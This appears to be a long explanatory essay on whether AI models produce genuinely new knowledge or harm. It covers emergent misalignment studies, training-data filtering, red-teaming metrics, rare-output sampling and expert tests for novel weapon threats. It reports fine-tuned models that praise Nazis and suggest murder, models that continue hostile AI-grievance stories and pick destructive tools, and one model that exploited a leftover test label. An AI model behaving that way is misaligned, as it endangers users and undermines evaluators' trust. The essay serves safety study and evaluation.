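Other proofs came earlier in 2026. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for more than fifty years. The conjecture is that if a network stays connected no matter which single link is cut, a set of loops can cover it so that every link lies on exactly two of them. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved a weak form of a theorem about quantum games and left the strong form open. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he describes trying GPT-5.5 on the strong form without much progress, about a month before OpenAI produced a solution. Aaronson lists this solution among several AI results in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. The result he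 finds most exciting is a new lower bound on the difficulty of computing the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant of a matrix.

These proofs are better evidence of discovery than many of the AI solutions to Erdős problems, because some of those solutions had been published decades earlier. Specialists had worked on these questions for years and would probably have known of a published proof, so the training data very likely contained none.

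*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) nevertheless argues that a model's knowledge is strictly confined within a boundary set by its training data. The argument builds on the set of input–output pairs that have a probability above zero in the data. In the narrowest reading, that set contains only the training examples, so a model could never write a new sentence. A reading loose enough to include the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture doesn't rule out discovery, so the claim has the same weakness as the loose sense of "rearrange" in the argument from public material. The argument is stronger for the paper's own subject, scientific data, because a model can't know the result of an experiment that nobody has run. A checker can supply such results, so a model with a checker can do more than a model alone.

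Search therefore works best where tests are quick, cheap and accurate. Unknown software flaws are a natural target because it is easy to check whether a program crashes, while a new idea in biology may need weeks of laboratory work to test. *Even more on AI and math* describes a different limit in mathematics, where there may not be enough people to understand all the proofs that AI now generates.

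### A trait that spreads from narrow training

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow task can make it hostile in general. They called this *emergent misalignment*, and *Nature* published their study in January 2026. According to Quanta Magazine, they fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. It contained 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. Nothing in the dataset marked the code as insecure.

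The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also praised the Nazis, recommended that AI enslave humans, and suggested murder to a user who was tired of their husband. The fine-tuning data contained no such statements.

The team compared this model with several controls. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that models trained on secure code did not turn hostile, and neither did models trained on insecure code in a harmless educational setting. The educational code was nearly identical, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter more than the code itself. The insecure-code models had become hostile rather than obedient. They gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often than models the team had fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests, yet one of them refused to give a recipe for napalm.

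The effect varies a lot between models. *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026) reports rates of up to about 50% for newer models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) repeated the test on a smaller open model with a different AI judge, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the others.

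| Model | Fine-tuning data | Hostile or otherwise misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% on eight selected questions, about 6% on a wider set |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Insecure code | Some, but fewer than GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o mini | Insecure code | None, unless the question asked for code |
| Newer, more capable models | Insecure code | Up to about 50% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Insecure code | 1.8% to 5.2% |
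| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | The same code as teaching material | 4.5% to 8.0% |

Nadaf's model did not reproduce the contrast with the educational control, and if anything reversed it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models and also found little visible effect from the original dataset. Their average rate on the usual eight questions was 0.00 after training on insecure code, although they gave more discriminatory answers in a larger test.

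That larger test covers eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and abuse, and measures each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

shift = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A model that goes from 20% to 60% therefore scores 0.5. Across 13 fine-tuning datasets, the average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Both extremes should be interpreted with caution. The fine-tuning method left much of Qwen's unusual architecture unchanged, and Ministral lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may come from reduced ability. Answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons shifted least, by no more than 0.176 for any model.

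Many other datasets produce the effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. Wrong advice in each subject made the model broadly misaligned, but correct advice did not. The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Betley's team also got hostile answers by training a model on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

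Wang and colleagues explain this with *personas*, kinds of character that a model learns from its pre-training text. They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern that was active in every misaligned model they examined, which they call the "toxic persona". Adding this pattern to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The team also produced misalignment through reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards. A reward carries far less information than a written example, so the team suspects that the training draws on something the model already represents.

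Researchers later looked for the origin of these personas. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four open models, searched a million web documents for matching text, and found stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single pattern made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Nadaf located a related structure in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking that structure during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random structure of the same size changed nothing. But blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task it was being fine-tuned on.

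Domingues and colleagues describe the cause as contested, partly because each explanation rests on different models and data. *Follow the Gradient* summarises a rival view, in which being bad in general is a more stable solution for training than being bad at one task.

If the persona explanation is right, the hostile statements were new relative to the fine-tuning data but not to the pre-training data, which contained many villains, and the insecure code cued the model to write like one. The model was recombining what it had learned, though nobody had asked it to. A safety test can easily miss this because, as one expert told Science Media Centre Spain, such a model may still refuse openly harmful requests while giving harmful answers to harmless ones.

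The effect is also fragile. Wang and colleagues reversed it with about 200 harmless examples. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports six fine-tuning runs in which half the data was ordinary chat, and only one produced significant misalignment, at 18%. The same expert rated the risk as low for users of standard commercial models and higher for organisations that fine-tune their own.

### Filtering documents out of the training data

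If an ability depends on particular documents, a model that wasn't trained on them should lack it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology related to biological weapons. They built a list of key terms and, in the strictest version of the filter, removed every document that contained two or more of them. This removed about 8% of the pre-training documents and 9% of those in a final training phase. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the filtered data and one on all of the data.

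To measure what the models had lost, the team tested them on background knowledge that is harmless in itself. They first had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. When the test didn't show the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. They kept their general knowledge and common sense, with no apparent loss outside biology.

The loss was also hard to reverse. The filtered models resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. Safeguards that developers add after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Unlike the knowledge missing from the filtered models, the memorised novels had only been suppressed by chatbot training, and further training brought them back.

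However, the filtered models did well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, so they could still use facts they lacked. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore recover much of the removed information if it was online. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the user could run the same search without the model, so the uplift may be small.

Talkie is a more recent and more extreme example. Its makers in effect filtered out everything written after 1930, and it too could use information supplied in the prompt. Telling a modern model to behave as if it were 1930 is no substitute for this filtering, because *Time Machine Experiments* notes that the instruction does not reliably remove later knowledge.

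*Connecting the Dots* raises the worry that a model might infer deleted facts from the documents that remain. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* evidently inferred few, but they were small and answered without step-by-step reasoning, and the filter was so broad that it probably removed most of the hints along with the facts. A much larger model with a narrower filter might infer more.

Filtering has worked less well against abusive behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained without toxic and harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge. Traits can also pass between models through data that looks clean. Hughes (2026),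 in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that models picked up violent tendencies from other models' output although the training data never mentioned violence, so a filter that searches for violent words would have found nothing to remove.

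## What red teaming finds and what it misses

Developers usually use red teaming to find out what harmful output people can get from a finished model. According to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), the practice began in the 1960s, when the US military ran Cold War simulations to anticipate Soviet threats.

To red team a language model, a team first chooses a harm, such as fake news or help with hacking, and then chooses testers, who may be specialists, members of the public or other language models. The testers try to elicit the harm, and a person or a program grades each answer. The team usually reports the results as a percentage, which is affected by every one of these choices.

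### Red teams in 2022

Perez, Huang and colleagues used one model to test another in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). The target was a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion weights. The testing model wrote 500,000 questions to open a conversation, and a third model, trained to recognise offensive text, marked 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) as offensive. The team then rewarded the testing model for drawing offensive replies, which raised the rate to over 40%. But 78% of its questions now contained the same word, so the higher rate came largely from repeatedly exploiting one weakness.

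Perez and colleagues also checked whether the chatbot was copying its training data. Only 1,709 of the 500,000 replies, about 0.3%, contained 13 or more consecutive words from that data. One offensive joke the chatbot told appears in the data 546 times. In a separate test, the chatbot gave out 2,790 different phone numbers, of which 479 were in the training data. The other 2,311 were new as text, but the copied numbers were more worrying because they included people's real mobile numbers and crisis helplines offered in the wrong context.

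Later that year, Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reported 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers on models of three sizes, each with four levels of safety treatment. Among models trained with human feedback, larger ones were harder to red team, while size made no clear difference for the others. The workers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful.

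Other people often disagreed with those ratings. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, and Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.32 on the original five-point scale and at most 0.55 when the reviewers' ratings were reduced to yes or no. Some workers had asked for bomb-making instructions, and the team did not know whether those workers could tell a good answer from a bad one. The team had also asked workers how actionable the answers were, but dropped the question because the ratings showed no clear pattern. The models had trained partly on computer code, but the team saw no attack that asked for malicious code.

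### Laboratory practice in 2026

Developers now combine these methods and publish the results in a "system card" when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers single harmful requests, longer conversations and tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, some with human testers and some automatically. Outside evaluators tested versions with and without harmlessness training. Anthropic also ran a live bug bounty for its previous models, which rewarded outsiders for finding weaknesses.

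OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with difficult requests from real use and from human red teamers. It also repeated jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new attacks with its own attacker models. OpenAI said it planned to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model's capabilities.

Testing a model with its safeguards in place shows what an ordinary user is likely to get. But a refusal doesn't show what the model could have produced, so it is also important to test the versions without safeguards to see what a user might get if the protection failed.

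### What the attack success rate measures

Most teams report an *attack success rate*:

attack success rate = (attempts that the grader counts as successful) ÷ (all attempts)

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found the attack success rate in 66 of them. The rate rises when a model answers forbidden requests and falls when it refuses, so it mainly measures the model's willingness to answer.

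A red team's success rate doesn't show whether a model's harmful output is new. Suppose meringue recipes had been forbidden in 2010. If one model printed the standard cookbook recipe in 90 of 100 attempts, the red team's success rate would be 90%. If another model refused 98 times and twice explained how to make meringue from chickpea liquid, the rate would be only 2%, even though only the second model gave a method that wasn't yet known.

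Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are a real example of the same problem. They have identical weights, and so the same knowledge, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. If their success rates on such requests differ, the safeguards are the reason. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusal rates don't show which model would give a hacker better help once it agreed.

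The attack success rate is an unreliable measure even of a model's willingness to comply, because graders disagree. Wan and colleagues had eight automated graders judge the same answers. Of 520 answers from Llama 3, one grader counted 1.9% as successful attacks, another 7.7%, and a human annotator 5.0%. The stricter grader missed 16 of the human's 26 successes, mostly fake news and fake reviews. Nearly all the extra cases the looser grader flagged were refusals, many of which mentioned bombs or weapons. The two graders also disagreed about whether Llama 2 or Llama 3 was easier to attack.

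The simplest grader in the study checked only for refusal phrases and counted any response without one as a success. By that standard, an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla counts as fake news. Other graders checked whether the model had done what the request asked, or whether the text was unsafe. An answer can meet either standard even if it only repeats information that has been in libraries for decades.

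### What a novelty grade would need

To grade novelty, a team would need a search baseline. Someone who hasn't seen the model's answer would spend a fixed time looking for a way to do the same thing with ordinary internet access. A second person would then compare the search results with the answer by meaning, since the wording will nearly always differ. This would show whether the content was public and how long it took to find, which matters if the model has collected it from ten obscure places.

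The team would also have to check that the answer is correct, which red teams often don't do. The human annotator in the study by Wan and colleagues counted steps for weapons or hacking as a success even if they would not work. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which many apparently successful jailbreaks had produced made-up answers, and other research in which attacks cut the quality of the answers by up to 92%. A team can test code by running it, but testing a claim about chemistry may require a laboratory. For the most dangerous subjects, nobody should do the experiment, so the team has to rely on an expert's opinion.

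Both checks need graders who know the field. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can program can judge a piece of code but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. A non-specialist could also mistake a textbook method for a new one because they had never come across it.

These checks can remove most of the apparent successes. The Erdős problems give a rough idea of how many, although they concern mathematics rather than harm. Feng and colleagues could grade 200 answers, and a grader who counted everything except refusals as a success would have passed all of them. Only five (2.5%) were correct solutions that also looked new. The rate for harmful instructions could be higher or lower, but evaluators can't estimate it from an attack success rate.

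### Studies of the harmful output itself

Some researchers have begun to examine what models write when they don't refuse. One large collection is HarmProfile, from August 2026. Ma and colleagues gathered 80,539 harmful outputs from 23 models, in 57 categories ranging from hate speech to malware, and scored each model on harmfulness and diversity. The harmfulness score is an average of two automatic ratings:

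harmfulness = 0.5 × (rating of how harmful each output is) + 0.5 × (share of comparisons won against other models)

In each comparison, GPT-4o mini picked the more harmful of two outputs. The diversity score combines the differences in wording, meaning and topic among a model's outputs.

The paper's summary states that both scores grow with model capability, but the evidence is much better for diversity. Capability, measured by users' votes on a public ranking site, had a correlation of 0.55 with diversity. If there were no real link, a correlation that strong would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The correlation with harmfulness was 0.35, which would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Within the Qwen3.5 family, diversity rose from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.60 for the largest. Harmfulness was 0.45 for the smallest model, 0.40 for the next, and between 0.61 and 0.66 for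 the three largest.

Ma and colleagues compared each model's outputs with one another, not with the training data or the web, so their diversity scores don't measure novelty. A model that copied a thousand different web pages would score well. Some of the study's descriptions suggest familiar material. The financial scams, for example, resembled known types of fraud. The scores also don't show whether instructions would work. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, is a weak judge of technical answers from much stronger models.

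The study's most useful result for red teams is that letting a model choose its own topics revealed only part of the hate speech it could write. In a follow-up experiment, the team had DeepSeek-V4-Flash generate more than 5,000 pieces of hate speech on topics it chose itself. New topics became rare after about 3,000, and later outputs mostly recombined old themes. To check whether the model had run out of ideas, the team asked GPT-5.5 for 100 topics that had not come up, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote valid hate speech on all of them.

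Cui, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can LLMs Threaten Human Survival?* that jailbroken answers, such as how to make a bomb, are "restatements of known facts" and pose a negligible practical threat. They use a test called ExistBench to find out whether models produce something worse. It has 2,138 openings in English and Chinese, in which an AI assistant describes a grievance against humans and is about to say what it will do. The tested model writes the continuation, and another model rates it from 0% to 100% for hostility and for the real-world severity of the threat.

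Most of the ten models continued in character even when instructed to be faithful assistants. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 66% for hostility and 40% for severity on the English openings. On ordinary forbidden requests, such as for bomb-making instructions, no model averaged above 10% on either scale. Cui and colleagues conclude that their test exposes far more severe threats than the usual tests do.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Both scales measure threats to humanity, so a request for bomb-making instructions would score low even if the model answered it in full. The openings are already hostile, and a model trained on many stories about rebellious machines can continue one by recombining parts of those stories. Cui and colleagues didn't search for earlier versions of the threats, and one of their examples, a nuclear strike, is not a new idea. The continuations go beyond restating facts,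 as fiction does, but the study doesn't show that they contain a new way of causing harm.

A more worrying part of ExistBench let the models call software tools, some meant to protect humans and others to destroy them. After a hostile opening, the models strongly tended to call the destructive ones. An agent can do damage by acting out a familiar story, even without any new knowledge.

### Rare outputs

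A model may refuse a request thousands of times and then answer it, because the software picks tokens with some randomness. As with repeated attempts at a hard problem, the probability of at least one harmful answer in n answers is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability that a single answer is harmful.

If each answer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, a red team that collects 1,000 answers has about a 1% chance of seeing a harmful one. If users then request 100,000 answers, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%, and if they request a million, it is above 99.99%. So a red team can easily miss a harmful output that is almost certain to occur after release.

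In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this with 313 harmful requests and five small open models. For each request, they generated one answer from the model's most likely tokens, then 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
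|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model classified the answers as harmful or harmless, and its mistakes add up over so many attempts. If it flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, it would report a harmful answer for about 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. The low figure for Olmo suggests that these errors don't explain most of the increase for Llama, provided that its error rate is about the same for every model tested.

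Collecting 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled k answers from the copy and corrected for the alteration:

estimated p = (1/k) × the sum, over all k answers, of h(x) × P(x) ÷ Q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if not, P(x) is the probability that the original model gives x, and Q(x) is the probability that the altered copy gives it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers from the copy are harmful, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely than the copy to give each harmful answer. The estimate is then 100 × 0.0001 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. In the team's tests, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling using a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside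 testers of commercial models usually lack.

The team also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's probability was about one in a million with the original wording and almost one in five with the worst rewording. Direct sampling supported this pattern. With 100 attempts per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of a set of requests in their original wording and to 61% in their worst rewording. A test that uses a single wording may therefore poorly predict what happens when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

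Angell and colleagues could predict the highest risk among requests they had held back, using estimates from the others. But they divided the reworded requests at random, so both groups probably contained different versions of the same questions. Predicting the risk of requests on new subjects would be harder.

An output can be rare without being new, as when a model almost always refuses to give a common recipe. Repeated attempts to get instructions also work less well than these figures suggest, because an answer that isn't a refusal may still be wrong, and the user needs a way to check it.

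### Weak elicitation and leading questions

Red teams can underestimate a model's abilities when their elicitation is weak, so their results are a lower limit on what the model can do. They may use too few attempts, too little computing time or the wrong tools, or they may not think of a question, as crowdworkers in 2022 failed to ask for malicious code. Testing a version without safeguards removes the refusals, but testers still have to think of the right questions.

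A test that finds nothing harmful also can't show that the risk is zero. If n independent answers contain nothing harmful, the probability of a harmful answer could still be up to about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,000 clean answers, that is 0.3%, or up to 3,000 harmful answers a day if users sent a million similar requests daily. This limit applies only to requests like those in the test. Accordingly, Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence" of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, not that none exists.

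Worrying results can also be hard to interpret. In a test of how well models run influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to reveal differences between strong models and its targets were simulated people. Uplift trials instead measure how well real people perform.

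Expert testers are the best judges of whether an answer is dangerous, but they may give the model the idea they are looking for. If a tester in 2010 had asked whether the liquid from a tin of chickpeas would whip like egg white, and the model had said yes, the discovery would still have been the tester's. Follow-ups can reveal as much as the first question, since an expert who says "close, but think about the temperature" has ruled out many wrong answers. This matters most for unpublished threats, including those studied by expert panels on new weapons and in a test on mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules. A team can reduce the problem by fixing the questions in advance, giving them to testers who don't know the answer, and crediting the model only with content that was absent from the prompts.

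## Tests for unpublished threats in biology and software security

To test whether a model can identify a new threat, an evaluator needs one that is real but unpublished. A published threat may be in the model's training data, and if nobody has thought of the threat yet, the evaluator has no correct answer to grade against. Suitable cases are rare in biology but common in software security, because a tester can try a software attack on a copy of the program and see whether it works.

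### The mirror bacteria experiment

On 12 December 2024, a group of scientists published a 299-page technical report warning that mirror bacteria could be catastrophic if anyone created and released them. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) describes an experiment on language models that Esvelt, who co-wrote the report, ran before it came out. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The idea of mirror-image life was already public, but the report's conclusions were not, so a model that reached them would have discovered them rather than copied them from its training data.

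Esvelt recruited twelve people with graduate training in biology who did not know about the report. They had an hour to answer three questions about what would happen if someone released a mirror-image version of a common bacterium. Ten, chosen at random, could use Claude Sonnet 3.5 and web search, while the other two could use only web search.

The scoring guide came from the unpublished report and rewarded correct predictions and explanations. One copy of Sonnet extracted the relevant phrases from each answer, and five copies of a model scored them out of 100. For comparison, Esvelt used the same method to score the most relevant public article he could find, a magazine piece from 2010. He also questioned Sonnet and the smaller Haiku 3.5 himself, and had each write a summary after 15 minutes.

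| Source of the answer | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten biologists with Sonnet 3.5 and web search (average) | 28.5 |
| Two biologists with web search alone (average) | 43.5 |
| The 2010 article | 36 |
| Sonnet 3.5, questioned by Esvelt | 80.2 |
| Haiku 3.5, questioned by Esvelt | 5 |

Sonnet gave the ten biologists no measurable uplift. Their lower average doesn't show that it hurt their performance, because the difference between the groups was not statistically significant and the other group had only two people. The transcripts show that Sonnet's early answers often contained a confident mistake that made the bacterium look harmless, and most participants seem to have accepted it.

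Esvelt got much more information out of the same model. He asked it to give examples, extrapolate and reconsider its claims, whether or not they were right, and tried not to reveal anything that would earn it marks. Haiku made a mistake similar to Sonnet's but repeated it however often he asked.

It is hard to know how much of the 80 points is due to Sonnet rather than to Esvelt. He knew the answer, so he could ignore tangents that distracted the biologists, and he writes that this almost certainly raised the score. Haiku's result is a partial check, because even a weak model should have been able to repeat the answer if his questions had given it away. But a stronger model can use subtler hints, and Esvelt could not be confident that he had helped both models equally. The automatic grading might also have favoured text written by a model, although Haiku's 5 points suggest that any such advantage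 was small.

The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that a 2024 model could reason its way to a conclusion absent from its training data. It gives no evidence that the model could have led an expert to that conclusion if the expert didn't already know where to look.

### Four stages of disclosure

Esvelt proposes ranking models by who could get a correct account of an unpublished threat from them.

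| Stage | Who could get a correct account of the threat | Model in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody, including an expert who already knows about the threat | Haiku 3.5 |
| 2 | Only an expert who already knows about it | Sonnet 3.5 |
| 3 | An expert who does not know about it | None |
| 4 | A person with no relevant skill | None |

A model at Stage 2 gives its user no new information. Esvelt favors testing for this stage because developers would get a warning, and time to add safeguards, before a later model reached Stage 3 or 4. He expects the boundaries between stages to be gradual and to vary by threat. A new model could also skip a stage, leaving developers without that warning.

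These stages come from one threat, twelve participants and one questioner. A real attacker might persist for months rather than an hour. The case may be unusually hard, since all 43 people who wrote the technical report and an accompanying article had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could flourish in the wild. A developer with advance notice of the report ran an even smaller test on a different leading model, which also fell short of Stage 3. Esvelt discloses that he co-founded SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, and that he had previously worked on evaluations with Anthropic, which makes both Claude models.

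The experiment can't fairly test current models. The report has been public for two years, so a model that answered the questions correctly today could be repeating the report.

### Anthropic's tests for help with new weapons

Anthropic tests whether its models could replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. It calls this level of ability CB-2. In September 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 using expert panels, a group brainstorming exercise, and automated tests on unpublished laboratory data. Most of the human testers used a version of the model without trained refusals.

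Specialists on the panels worked with the model on dangerous scenarios and then rated its uplift from 0 to 4. A 0 meant the model offered nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 4 meant it offered rare, crucial insights that few experts could provide. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. No expert had yet given any model a 4.

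The experts also judged most of the scenarios feasible. But they had guided the model while it developed them, so the ratings partly reflect the experts' own knowledge, just as Esvelt's questions may have reflected his. Anthropic separately asked some scientists on its staff to attempt a new design. They reported that the model contributed a great deal, but that they needed their own expertise to ask useful questions. Their plans had large gaps and received only a marginal feasibility rating.

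For the exercise in generating ideas, Anthropic chose a beneficial problem that calls for similar skills. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The two teams with expertise in plant disease scored slightly higher overall than the three without it, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups apart. One team without this expertise beat a team that had it on every measure and received the highest score for innovation. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

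This result is somewhat at odds with a finding that the model cannot replace specialists. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the non-specialists largely overcame their lack of expertise. But five teams is a very small sample, nobody tested the plans in a laboratory or a field, and the specialists spotted a technical trade-off that the model had missed.

The automated tests came closer to measuring discovery. In one, Mythos 5.1 received a set of biological sequences, each with its score from an experiment, but no description of what the experiment measured. It had to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that would score as highly as possible. The data was unpublished, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

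The company that supplied the data had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in this field since 2018. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts. Its average design score beat those of three-quarters of the people, and its prediction scores beat those of nine-tenths. One attempt at prediction beat the best person. The model's results improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it more time, along with reports and scores from earlier attempts by another Claude model. In a second test, it used its own knowledge to predict how variants of a harmless virus would behave and outperformed a simple application of specialised software.

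Mythos 5.1 can therefore go beyond its training data when it has measurements to learn from and a definite quantity to improve. It was much worse at choosing what to work on. Both specialists and non-specialists reported that it didn't give them ideas they didn't already have, and it tended to return to the same design however they prompted it. According to Anthropic, it "reliably recombined and extended published knowledge" but rarely produced anything the reviewers thought genuinely new. When it went beyond the published literature, users needed expertise to tell promising ideas from speculation.

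Poor judgement was the other main weakness. The model rarely challenged a badly framed question, offered optimistic plans until a user objected, and sometimes presented guesses as precise figures. It almost never invented a reference, but occasionally misreported what a real one had found. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while other users carried them into their later work. The biologists in Esvelt's experiment had the same difficulty with Sonnet two years earlier.

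Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. The testers' reports suggest the model is closer to Stage 2 than Stage 3 on Esvelt's scale, but the comparison is loose because Anthropic's panels had no hidden answer for the model to find.

### How secure that conclusion is

For the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic had called the same conclusion "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model can therefore add considerable risk even if it can't replace a leading specialist. As a precaution, Anthropic restricted access to some of both Mythos models' biological abilities. When it tested Claude Opus 5.5 later in September 2026, Anthropic again found only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 and several of the same weaknesses.

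Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 that month agreed that it had probably not reached CB-2. They were less satisfied with Anthropic's method, which relied heavily on the subjective ratings of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of them chemists. With so few raters, one person's score matters a lot, as the 0 from one chemist shows.

The reviewers also thought the computing budget for the sequence test was too small. Anthropic allowed each attempt one million tokens, worth about $50 at its own prices. The reviewers estimated that the human participants received resources worth two to ten times as much. Models often do better on hard problems with a larger budget, so the test may have understated Mythos 5.1's ability. Anthropic also suspects that the version without trained refusals, which most of the panels used, had worse judgement than the finished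 model, so those panels may have understated its ability too.

The reviewers' most serious objection was that no independent organisation seemed to have checked the conclusion. Anthropic had given outside groups a near-final version of the model to test for other risks, but disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks. An outsider could have reviewed the private evidence even without running new tests. The reviewers expected this level of testing to be too shallow for more powerful models.

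In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of a more capable model. Access to Mythos was limited to organisations that apply for work in biomedicine or cybersecurity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of a larger exercise in generating ideas, in which teams using the model had 16 hours, or about two working days, to make plans. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce these plans, compared with 8.4 days for plans made with Opus 5.5.

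No plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, however, and Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mythos 5.2 tended to overestimate the novelty of small variations on existing work, so a model's own claim that its idea is new is poor evidence. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but notes that Anthropic has not said what score would have changed it. He doubts that the method would catch the decisive improvement in advance.

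### Evidence from other developers' models

OpenAI sets numerical thresholds for its tests, which makes its conclusions easier to check. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests related to new biological threats, including three new ones that used unpublished laboratory measurements. Each test required the model to predict experimental results it had not been given, and Astra missed the threshold in all four. In three tests, higher scores were better, and Astra's best results were 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60, 0.40 against 0.60, and 0.45 against 0.75. In the fourth, lower scores were better, and its best result was 12.6 against a threshold of 9.4.

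Astra did not reach any of the four thresholds, but the exact thresholds are partly guesswork. OpenAI calls three of them difficult to set and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The tasks are also harmless stand-ins. OpenAI thinks a model that does badly on them probably can't design something dangerous, but a model could do well and still be unable to carry out a whole project.

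Two older tests show how such scores can mislead. In one, the model had to pick the correct candidates from a group of five without being told how many were correct. Some versions of Astra inferred from a label left in the test software that only one was. The other test compared the model's designs with a computer program's predictions, so a model could have scored well by copying the program's mistakes. OpenAI is retiring both tests and wants to rely more on measurements from real experiments.

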